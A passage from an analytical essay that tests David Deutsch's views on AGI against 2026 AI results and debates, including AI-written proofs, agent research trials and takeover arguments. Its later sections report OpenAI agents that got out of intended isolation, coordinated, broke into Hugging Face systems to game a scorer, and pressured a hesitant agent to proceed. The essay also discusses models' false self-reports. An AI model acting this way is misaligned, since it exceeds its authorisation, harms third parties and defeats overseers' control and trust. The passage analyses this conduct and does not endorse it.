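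People chose the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI's reason for attempting it is part of the dispute about where the ideas came from. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the effort began on 1 September, after the company heard rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. About 100 copies of OpenAI's system first worked on the simpler Euler equations for some 50 hours. Roughly 10,000 copies then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

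According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Alpöge and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Even if the denial is true, a rumour that a neighbouring problem has been solved is useful, because it suggests that this one can now be solved and which answer to look for. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone had expected this problem to be the next million-dollar problem to be solved.

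In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the proof is technically correct, but they are much less satisfied with its 166 pages as an explanation. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written for humans", but thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

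If people succeed in rewriting the proof, the understanding may have been in the original, or they may have created it while rewriting. A Lean certificate cannot show which, because it establishes only that the conclusion follows.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from a model it had not released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

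The model produced these results differently from the Navier–Stokes effort. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, says that nearly all of them came from a single copy of the model answering a single prompt. This leaves less room for people to have steered the search, although OpenAI has not published the prompts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes some exceptions to the standard procedure, such as a person editing the write-up of the result on the Riemann hypothesis.

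The checking is far from finished. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those he examined had a Lean proof.

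By late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even when a proof is formalised, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier batch.

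Mathematicians also disagree about the quality of the texts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Both could be right, since a badly written paper can contain a correct and important proof.

The most interesting uncertainty for the argument about AI is whether people or a model posed the problems. OpenAI says it gave the model about 4,000 of them. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that a model had posed these problems. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of what Masrani and Deutsch consider the hard part, although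 a program can generate thousands of questions without being able to identify which are worth asking.

First Proof (2026), a smaller test run by mathematicians, gives a better idea of how reliable such proofs are when nobody has selected the successes. It gave AI systems ten research problems that had known solutions of at most twelve pages, and thirty experts graded the anonymised answers. Astra solved seven without human input, for $36, and a system that academics had built around it solved nine, for $1,888. The experts found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers, and a missing citation can make a borrowed idea look like a new one.

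### Research that no program can score

Claims in empirical science are harder to assess because they have no equivalent of Lean. An experiment can test a hypothesis, but it can't show whether a model or the people working with it thought of the hypothesis.

Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but whose answers were not yet public. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a prediction model was built for. They gave each question to an agent (a language model, here Claude Opus 4.8, that can run programs and carry out long tasks), along with six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then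 graded the results.

Both graders rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Neither faulted the engineering. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own, but they dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small, weak tests. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five.

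Popper had this mistake in mind when he defended some dogmatism in science. The agents also generalised too readily. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that they did not help, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

The agents had access to AI reviewers. One of these, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and many of its objections matched those that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and did not look for a better idea. So a process that includes both conjecture and criticism can still produce nothing of value if the criticism never leads to a new conjecture.

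This is the best evidence here for the defenders' side, but Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but both models are older than Astra, and newer models may do better. The graders also found some minor results interesting. Failing to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS does not show that a system cannot create explanations, since most people could not write one either.

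### Selection, training data and human help

The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, complains that with AI results in mathematics, "successes are announced and failures are not". This makes it impossible to work out how often the systems succeed. The unreported failures matter less to the case against premise 4, because one genuine counterexample would refute the premise regardless of how many attempts failed. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a new model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős's about distances between points. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, objects that the announcement did not show that the new model was more capable, because a mathematician got a publicly available model to reproduce the result. This objection also does little to weaken the case against premise 4, because if it is right, two trained models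 could produce the result instead of one.

Undisclosed training data are a more serious obstacle. An open problem has no published solution, but the training data may contain the decisive idea in a paper on something else. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August 2026 used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although the company had initially said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Outsiders can discover such borrowing only if they happen to know the right paper. They also cannot judge how much people helped when a company does not disclose its prompts.

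Even full disclosure would not fully explain how the system reached its answer. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results, but a summary may omit much of the computation that produced a proof. Deutsch wants to know whether a system chose its problem and understood its solution, and a correct proof does not establish either, even if a reader finds it illuminating.

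## What defenders predicted and how they have answered language models

Popper held that a theory deserves credit only if it rules out something that might have happened. Deutsch and others have commented on AI since before chatbots became common, so one can compare what their view ruled out at each date with what happened afterwards.

### Before ChatGPT

In 2012 Deutsch wrote that research on AGI had made no progress in six decades. Later events cannot refute that claim, because it was about the past. That same autumn, however, a trained network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present boom. Deutsch also made a claim about the future in *Creative blocks*, where he wrote that the techniques that suffice for other programs cannot produce what distinguishes human brains, and that no amount of improvement at programs' present tasks will produce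 it either. If he is right, no score on those tasks would be evidence of progress towards AGI.

Patel interviewed Deutsch in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT, and also wrote an essay called *Contra David Deutsch on AI*. In the interview, Deutsch blamed software, not hardware, for most people's difficulties with intellectual tasks. Patel pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart have a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that people's hardware differs. Deutsch replied that parents might be unknowingly responding to some unidentified trait that the twins share. That is possible, but an unidentified trait could explain almost any correlation, so the explanation is easy to vary, which is Deutsch's own criterion for a bad explanation.

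Patel also described a cat that opens a door by jumping from a worktop onto the handle, which it has never seen another cat do. This looked to him like a guess and a test, and so like a limited kind of creativity, which Deutsch's all-or-nothing view excludes. Deutsch answered that a wolf running through a forest also meets a pattern of trees it has never seen, and that its genes contain a program sophisticated enough to cope. He didn't consider this creative, because the next wolf would do the same in the same circumstances. But Deutsch holds that an AGI is a program too, and two copies of it in the same state would presumably also do the same thing.

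He then gave storytelling as an example of something animals cannot do. He called it a typical creative activity, of the same kind as forming an explanation. Language models were already writing short stories at the time, and before the end of the year ChatGPT was writing them for anyone who asked.

Patel asked Deutsch about a network that makes its owner a trillion dollars after training on financial history. Deutsch gave the credit to whoever thought of the way to search for trades. Patel objected that systems such as AlphaZero start as almost blank networks, so the network must have worked out the winning moves. Deutsch allowed that this was possible in chess, but not in the economy, where most value comes from new knowledge. His example was the idea that a smartphone would be good to have, at a time when most people thought it would fail. An AGI could have that idea, he said, "but no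 AI could". His concession about chess means that a trained program can find out something its makers did not know.

He gave further examples that September in an interview with the Dutch research organisation TNO, *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022). He said a program that beats the world chess champion cannot write a book about how it won, because it does not know what it did. A program might point to the part of an X-ray that led it to diagnose cancer, but so far none could propose that there was a new disease and explain how it develops. No program yet worked by speculation and criticism, as Popper said thinkers do. When the interviewer brought up antibiotics discovered by AI, Deutsch said he thought the programs had matched chemical properties with those of bacteria, which is not really explanatory knowledge.

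### What Deutsch has said about ChatGPT

In *The Deutsch Files I*, released in January 2024, Deutsch told the investor Naval Ravikant that he had expected to wait decades for a chatbot as good as ChatGPT. He was using it many times a day, and his view of AGI was "unchanged". In September 2025 he said on Sana's podcast *Strange Loop* that language models had perhaps doubled his writing speed. He said they were going in "a great direction", but that it was almost the opposite of the direction of AGI.

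Some of Deutsch's reasons were faults he had found himself. He asked an image generator for a picture of Socrates among his friends, with the young Plato a little taller, and mentioned that Plato was a wrestler. It drew Plato bare-chested, and Deutsch could not get it to add clothes in three or four more prompts. He remarked that even the worst human artist understands a request to change one thing into another. This evidence concerns a 2023 image generator, and later ones can usually make such changes. Deutsch also compared ChatGPT to students who practise until they have a feel for maths tests but never learn any maths.

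Deutsch ordered ChatGPT to disobey him. By his account, it tried to obey and did not understand the request. The order is a paradox because disobeying it means obeying it. Newer chatbots can explain this readily, which answers his complaint about understanding. But Deutsch thinks creativity requires actual disobedience, which explaining the paradox does not demonstrate.

Deutsch defended that view against the psychologist Steven Pinker in December 2023, in a conversation recorded by Walker, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He argued that nobody in 1900 would have guessed that uranium could be used to generate plentiful electricity, so a machine built then and unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted that a creative machine needs freedom in what it thinks about, but asked why it also needs freedom in its goals. Deutsch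 answered that the machine would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and sunlight, and so would need values it could change.

The mathematical results of 2026 favour Pinker here. Nearly all the manuscripts OpenAI released in October came from a model answering a single prompt. The model must have chosen between approaches many times, yet it kept working on the problem it had been given. Deutsch could reply that a proof seldom leads as far from its starting point as electricity led from steam engines, or that these proofs contain nothing creative.

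Pinker thought ChatGPT was already fairly creative, and mentioned a poem about electrons that Deutsch had put on his website. Deutsch replied that even a calculator can print a number nobody has seen before. This is a good answer to anyone who equates creativity with novelty, but Deutsch did not say what the poem lacked.

In *The Deutsch Files I*, Deutsch maintained that creativity is impossible to define, because any system that met a definition would be confined to the formal system that the definition sets up. For example, he said that a program given only Peano's axioms, the standard rules for whole numbers, could never produce Gödel's theorem, because the theorem involves going outside that system. This example is mistaken. Mathematicians can translate Gödel's first incompleteness theorem into a statement about whole numbers and derive it from Peano's axioms, and in 1986 Natarajan Shankar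 had a computer check a proof of the theorem. Deutsch could more plausibly say that nobody knows how to get from the axioms to the *idea* of such a proof. And if creativity has no definition, it is unclear what the claim that language models lack it rules out.

In March 2023 Deutsch told Ferriss, in *David Deutsch and Naval Ravikant*, that some programs have all the attributes of human thinking and others do not, and that we do not know what distinguishes them. This leaves open how he can tell which kind ChatGPT is. He could reply that people distinguished living things from stones long before they had a theory of life. That reply works for clear cases such as stones, but biologists still argue about whether viruses are alive.

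### Chomsky's examples

The linguist Noam Chomsky also used Popper against ChatGPT in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), a *New York Times* essay written with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull. Chomsky is not a follower of Deutsch, and he thinks human understanding has inborn limits. But the essay cites Popper's remark that science seeks explanations, which are powerful and highly *improbable* theories, and contrasts such theories with programs that deal in probabilities.

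The contrast is mistaken because it involves two different kinds of probability. Popper called a bold theory improbable because it contains many claims about the world and could therefore easily be false. A language model assigns probabilities to the next words in a text. The words "the curvature of space-time" are very probable after "Einstein explained gravity as", however bold the theory was when Einstein proposed it.

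The essay's examples are more specific than most of Deutsch's, which makes them easier to check:

- The apple. To say that a dropped apple will fall is a prediction, while an explanation adds that it would not have fallen but for gravity. Chatbots now give both and can work out what the apple would do on an orbiting space station. Much of this comes from their training text, so it does not show that a model could have thought of gravity.
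- The stubborn man. The essay warned that a program may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to people, when it means that nobody can reason with him. Current chatbots read the sentence correctly. The essay has made it famous, so fresh sentences such as "Mary is too clever to fool" are a better test, and chatbots handle these too.
- Impossible languages. The essay claimed that such programs learn languages no human could learn as easily as real ones. Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small models on English and on scrambled versions of it, including one that placed a grammatical marker by counting words. The models learned English more efficiently than the impossible versions.
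- Mars. ChatGPT declined to give a moral opinion on making Mars habitable. Its makers had trained it to avoid such opinions, so this says more about company policy than about what training can achieve.

The experiment counts against the essay's claim about languages, which ruled out a specific result. The essay warned only that a program *may* get the example about the stubborn man wrong, so a correct answer does not contradict it. Neither result bears on the essay's central claim, that machine learning cannot propose a new causal explanation.

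### The exchange with Altman

On stage in Berlin on 24 September 2025, Altman put a much harder case to Deutsch. Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’* reports that the publisher Mathias Döpfner asked Altman about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by connecting Deutsch live from Oxford. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes Altman's hypothetical, in which GPT-8 had really solved quantum gravity and could say how and why, although its output still looked like a language model's. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

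Windows Central objects that a system could solve quantum gravity without mastering other subjects. The objection is fair if AGI means broad capability, but Deutsch can reject it because he thinks anything able to create one new explanation can create any explanation.

He cares about the story because, as The Decoder quotes him, we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". In his view, people choose their motivations and do not mechanically turn them into actions, as a program turns prompts into output. He would therefore be less impressed by the same equations if somebody had told the program to find them.

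A trained system could tell such a story even if it were not true. Scientists' memoirs and prize lectures are full of accounts of how someone came upon a problem, and a program trained on them can write another. Language models already give inaccurate accounts of how they do arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

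People give false accounts of themselves too. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they did not mention its position, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Nobody takes this as proof that the shoppers lack general intelligence, so a program's false account of itself cannot prove that the program lacks it.

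A program's story is at least easier to check than a person's. Its engineers would know whether anyone had asked for quantum gravity. They could also restart the program from the same state with one thing changed. If it said a puzzle about black holes had led it to the problem, they could remove the papers on that puzzle from its reading and see whether it still chose quantum gravity. Even if the story passed these checks, a critic could say that training had given the program its taste for famous problems. But people also get many of their tastes from parents and teachers, and Deutsch still counts their choices as their own.

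On the Sana podcast that same month, Deutsch gave a different sign of AGI: a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, rather than anything in a machine. The two answers are compatible if a theory would show that AGI was on its way and GPT-8's story would show that it had arrived. Deutsch did not concede to Altman that training could produce such a system, but he did accept GPT-8's story as a sign of AGI. If GPT-8 came from training, that story would refute premise 4.

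### What the statements ruled out

Deutsch made some of these claims casually in conversation, and those with "so far" or "at the moment" were reports rather than forecasts. The table includes one claim by a follower, from *AGI isn't close*, that AI cannot by itself solve problems that have not yet existed.

| Claim | What would contradict it | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Storytelling takes creativity, which only an AGI has (2022) | Stories told by a program that is not an AGI | Contradicted, unless programs' stories don't count |
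| No AI could have an idea like the smartphone (2022) | A program that first thinks of a successful product most people would have dismissed | No well-known case |
| A champion chess program cannot write a book on how it won (2022) | A true account by such a program | Open: a plausible book is easy, a true one hard to verify |
| AI cannot by itself solve problems that have not yet existed | Success at a newly invented problem | Contradicted, if unfamiliar games count |
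| A creative system cannot be obedient (2023) | New explanations from a program that does as it is told | Disputed |
| Language models will not prove the Riemann conjecture "or anything like it" (2024) | Such a proof | See below |
| Language models understand nothing (2024) | Deutsch names no observation | Untestable as it stands |
| Better language models are not progress towards AGI (2025) | An AGI produced by improving them | Untestable until then |

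The boldest prediction was Deutsch's, that chatbots would not prove the Riemann conjecture or "anything like it". He was arguing that they do not learn mathematics, and he said that if they proved the conjecture, "then I'm wrong". Nobody has proved it, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the same list of million-dollar problems. It is hard to see how that would not count as "anything like it". If the proof holds up and its main ideas did not come from other mathematicians' unpublished work, the forecast was wrong.

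Deutsch's forecast assumed that training cannot produce creativity and that proving such a theorem requires it. He could keep the first assumption and give up the second, perhaps by pointing out that mathematicians have found little understanding in the 166 pages. But his forecast was about proving the theorem and did not require the proof to be illuminating. He would also have to say that a program can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics without creativity.

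### The charge of moving the goalposts

Defenders can answer that they never accepted the standard for AGI that critics attribute to them. In 2012, long before ChatGPT, Deutsch objected to judging AGI by performance. On the Sana podcast, the Spotify executive Gustav Söderström argued that if people can hardly tell a language model's output from a person's, the simplest explanation is that the model does what people do. Deutsch replied that Alan Turing had never meant his imitation game as a test of AGI, and that people do many things, such as mental arithmetic, that create no knowledge. On this view, a machine that takes over such work is no closer to being a person.

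This defence works well against anyone who cites exam results or the Turing test, but less well for storytelling, which Deutsch himself had chosen as an example of creativity. If people learn that a task needs no creativity only when a machine does it, the theory doesn't help them predict which tasks those will be. Deutsch's surprise at ChatGPT suggests the same, because his theory gave him no way to predict how well a program without understanding could hold a conversation.

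Popper accepted that a philosophical theory may be irrefutable and still open to criticism. Deutsch similarly told Patel that no experiment could disprove his belief that every interesting problem is soluble, but that the alternatives are bad explanations. He could defend premise 4 in the same way, but it would then be a philosophical argument about training, without the support that a scientific theory gains by surviving severe tests. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* compares the hope that scaling will produce a mind with the old belief that meat turns into maggots. Francesco Redi tested that belief in the seventeenth century by covering the meat, and no maggots appeared on it. The comparison would be more convincing with an equally simple experiment on language models.

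Some critics also make predictions that are hard to refute. In The Deep Dish's *AI doom highlights*, a writer who expects AGI to need a very different kind of algorithm reports readers' replies. One reader predicts that "sufficiently powerful" reinforcement learning will select for creativity and agency. If a trained model has neither, that reader can always say that the training was not powerful enough.

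## Which systems arguments about AI risk should be about

Premise 5 has the largest practical consequences. If warnings about AGI do not apply to current AI systems or their successors, companies and governments can treat those systems like any other technology. Premise 5 depends on premise 4 and on a division between tools and persons, and that division can fail even if training never produces an AGI.

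### Tools and persons

In his 2019 essay, Deutsch treats every present AI as an obedient tool. He writes that giving Siri humiliating tasks may be weird but does Siri no harm. He thinks such tools are dangerous in the way weapons are, when what he calls the enemies of civilisation get them. An AGI, in his view, would be a universal explainer and therefore a person. He compares making one to raising a child, and thinks its makers should give it full human rights and membership of their culture. If they tried to control it, he argues, they would be keeping a slave who was entitled to rebel.

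He had put this more sharply in *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), an interview with the writer Sam Harris in which he still used "AI" for what he now calls AGI. He called the idea that AIs are more dangerous than humans "racist", and compared plans to shackle them with the age-old effort to stop teenagers from having ideas of their own.

Deutsch also thinks courts could deal with a criminal AGI. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that punishment cannot threaten a program that can restore itself from a backup. Deutsch answers that a running copy needs hardware, which the original would have to share with it, so copying is expensive and a fine would punish the AGI. He compares an AGI that uses a backup to escape the consequences of its crimes to a gangster boss who lets his minions take the blame.

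The moral part of this position is strong. If a program were a person, confining it or forcing it to work would require the same kind of justification as doing so to a human being. But the division is a guide to risk only if every dangerous system is either a person or a tool that does what its owners want.

### Whether a mind would go on making paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Deutsch told Harris that this story assumes morality rests on a deepest goal, which a mind uses to judge everything else and can never revise. He thinks that moral ideas improve through error correction, as scientific ones do, and that all of them are open to revision. People are born with a fear of heights, for example, yet some skydive for fun. On this view, a mind that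 can rethink any of its ideas could also rethink its goal of making paperclips.

However, being able to reconsider a goal is not a reason to give it up. Suppose a mother could take a pill that would end her love for her children. She can consider it, but she would refuse because she loves them. Similarly, a machine that cared only about paperclips could work out that it would make fewer of them if it came to care about something else. Deutsch might say that no creative mind cares about only one thing. That is true of people, but evolution gave people many drives, so they are poor evidence about a machine that starts with one.

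Even if Deutsch is right that an AGI's goals never stay fixed, this is not very reassuring, because an AGI that can abandon the goal of making paperclips can also abandon kindness. He himself writes that, without running an AGI, nobody can prove from its initial state what it will never think. His confidence comes from the culture in which he expects AGIs to grow up. When Harris asked whether someone could deliberately build a paperclip maximiser, Deutsch said that our culture has imperfect ways of preventing this and that there is "no fundamental reason" why it can't happen. Harris pointed out that this is much weaker than a claim about the nature of computation.

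The argument also applies only to minds that can rethink everything, including their goals. A program that pursues a fixed goal because it cannot question that goal is a tool by Deutsch's definition, and he has given no reason to think the program would stop pursuing the goal.

### Creativity forced into one channel

Deutsch argues that a single-minded machine would be less capable, because the more a person's creativity is forced into a "monomaniacal channel", the worse it copes with unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is his account of the conformist societies of prehistory, which produced almost nothing new. On this view, a fanatical AGI would get stuck while the free people opposing it kept thinking of new defences.

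Free societies have been much more inventive than rigid ones, but a restricted mind may still do well enough, even if it would have done better in freedom. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev led the design of a successful bomber, the Tu-2, while a prisoner. The danger from a single-minded machine depends on how it compares with the people defending against it, who may have to close every gap when it needs only one. Deutsch told Harris that knowledge "need only be misused once" to end the whole human project, so he can't rely on the free side winning in the long run.

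### Equal reach and unequal speed

Some people fear that AGIs would be to humans as humans are to insects. Deutsch replies with his argument from universality. He holds that once technology has equalised speed and memory, human brains can think anything an AGI can.

Harris asked Deutsch about machines that think a million times faster than people. In a week, they would do about 20,000 years of thinking, and their aims could move far from ours. Deutsch answered that they would first have done one year of thinking, and that people could still adopt their better ideas at that point and talk them out of the worse ones. But at that speed a year of thinking takes about 32 seconds, so his answer depends on his further claim that machines will speed up gradually and that people will be able to add the same technology to their brains.

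Harris then asked what would happen if fast machines turned out to be easier to build than brain implants. If machines think ten times as fast as people, and implants that close the gap arrive ten years later, the machines will have done a century of thinking by then. Deutsch found this order of events rather implausible but accepted it for the sake of argument. He said the gap in values would be like the one between us and our descendants in 20,000 years. Harris objected that the machines, unlike those descendants, would be here and able to harm us.

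Deutsch has a better argument against a sudden takeoff. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he points out that an AGI would need experiments to improve its own hardware, and that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Pinker gives the example of clinical trials. This limit is real in medicine and chip manufacturing but much weaker in mathematics and software, where running the experiment is itself a computation.

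Copying also affects the risk. Deutsch told Pinker that our society is "incredibly good" at bringing people up, since at most one child in 100 million or so becomes a serious danger to it. But children differ from one another, whereas if a company ran a million copies of an AGI with a dangerous flaw, all of them would start with that flaw. The expense Deutsch mentions would not prevent this if the company paid for the hardware, and copying a trained program is far quicker than raising and educating another engineer.

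None of this contradicts universality. Two human armies have the same reach in Deutsch's sense, but the one with more soldiers, better weapons and better communications usually wins.

### Pinker's objection to the division

Pinker is no more worried about AI takeover than Deutsch is, but for different reasons. He thinks intelligence is a set of mechanisms, each suited to certain problems, and doubts that AGI is a coherent idea. He would build AIs "as tools rather than as agents or rivals". When Deutsch told him that the most plausible AGI catastrophe was a slave revolt, Pinker asked why a powerful computer would care whether it was a slave. Following Hume, he holds that what a system wants is separate from what it knows, so its makers could give it goals that it would happily serve forever. Deutsch replied that he wouldn't call such a system general.

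Pinker's separation of goals from knowledge is also the starting point for Bostrom's paperclip story. If a machine of any intelligence can have the goal of serving people, another can have the goal of making paperclips. Pinker's premise therefore allows the paperclip scenario, although he called it preposterous. The outcome depends on whether designers manage to give the machine the goals they intend.

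Deutsch and Pinker agreed about present systems. Deutsch compared them to driverless cars. People argue about how much safer than human drivers the cars should be, and engineers then build them to that standard. He thinks research on AGI safety is premature, like research on the safety of starships when nobody knows what will power them. Pinker added that most safety is part of what a product is for. For example, preventing bursts is part of designing a bicycle tyre, not a separate job for a second team.

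Walker asked whether competition might reward developers who cut corners. Pinker answered that a sophisticated system needs a large network of people, who work under the ordinary constraints of companies and institutions. That is a reason to doubt that a teenager in a basement could build one, but Walker was asking about competing developers, which may well be large companies.

The comparison with cars also has a weakness, because engineers can agree in advance to count deaths per mile, but an agent that can write and run its own programs may do harm in ways nobody has thought of measuring.

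### The division on the Effective Altruism Forum

Followers of Deutsch have presented his distinction between AI and AGI on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers consider AI a threat to human survival. One follower argued in the Future Fund prize entry that all the fear surrounding AGI is unnecessary, because today's AI is a "mindless machine" and a real AGI would be like another race of people. The essayist who compared scaling with spontaneous generation had considered AI humanity's greatest threat for about a decade before reading Deutsch.

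That essayist argues that a mind that surpassed us intellectually should also surpass us morally, if its reasoning is genuine, because moral progress depends on better explanations. On this view, it would be contradictory for a system to master physics but not see why murder is wrong. But murderers generally know that murder is wrong, and can often explain why. Deutsch is more careful, and expects some AGIs to be criminals, as some humans are.

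The essay also uses Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, since anyone who could predict the content of a future discovery would already have made it. The essayist uses this against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman. The argument is sound about the content of discoveries. But the essayist then predicts that AI systems will remain tools, will not become creative persons without a breakthrough in our understanding of minds, and will not cause long-term unemployment. By Popper's argument, the essayist can't rule out that people will soon discover something dangerous.

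One commenter found Deutsch's ideas promising but treated them as conjectures, an approach critical rationalists ought to welcome. The commenter had looked, without much success, for academic philosophers who had seriously examined *The Beginning of Infinity*. The essayist agreed that everything in the book was open to criticism but had not yet seen a substantial critique.

A commenter on the prize entry agreed that AGI would take major conceptual breakthroughs but rejected the entry's account of machine learning. The commenter wrote that a trained program comes from a trial-and-error machine and is not just a set of commands. This matters for the idea of an obedient tool, because engineers who find a program by trial and error have not chosen everything it will do and may have to watch it to learn what it does.

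### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the cybersecurity capabilities of several models with reduced safeguards. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. About 700 then joined in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

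According to the part of the report on Redwood Research's site, the instructions made it clear that agents would fail a task unless they solved it in one particular way. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a general way to get a cheat accepted, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

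The investigators had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that agents joined the attack even though they described it in their reasoning as outside the task. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn more about the scorer. These findings contradict Fortune (2026), which had reported a month earlier that the models were just completing a task and may not have regarded their work as cheating.

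These records don't support the idea of a slave revolt. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that they most often said they had joined to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

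The programs in this incident had instructions, wrote that they were going beyond them, and continued. That does not fit the obedience in "Totally Obedient Moron", a phrase Deutsch borrows for every computer program so far because, he says, none has any idea what it is doing or why. He could answer that these programs were obeying their training, but in that sense every trained program is obedient, so calling one obedient doesn't tell its owners whether it will do what they ask.

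The agents' owner was a company trying to find out how dangerous its models were, not an enemy of civilisation either. If a follower of Deutsch says instead that the agents truly disobeyed, then they would seem to be persons, and OpenAI would seem to have imprisoned the main model when it quarantined it afterwards, which few of his followers would want to say.

### Reading the incident as an engineering fault

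A defender can do better by treating the incident as a malfunction. A machine that injures someone after its owner removes the guard has not rebelled. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports this reading with a list of fairly ordinary causes:

- Training had rewarded complicated forms of cheating.
- The agents rarely gave up. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198.
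- OpenAI had trained models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes that this habit carried over to agents that should have worked alone.

One episode fits this reading especially well. An agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI uses the case to show how agents could be manipulated by goals from other agents. An agent that can be steered this way looks like a tool controlled by the wrong source.

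*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI wrongly thinks the problem is mostly prosaic. Some evidence supports this objection. In Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research notes that OpenAI's agents also cheated on tests unrelated to cybersecurity, which suggests to him that the problem has deeper roots. The article also mentions similar incidents with models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But a widespread fault can still be an engineering fault. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its account of the causes, because the investigators' agreement with the company did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

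This reading is a problem for premise 5 because anyone who accepts it concedes a point that people worried about AGI have long made. They warn that a program trained to get high scores may get them in ways its makers never intended, and may defeat its makers' controls in the process. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". If the incident was a fault in a tool, then some of the arguments about the dangers of AGI apply to tools.

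### Harm without personhood

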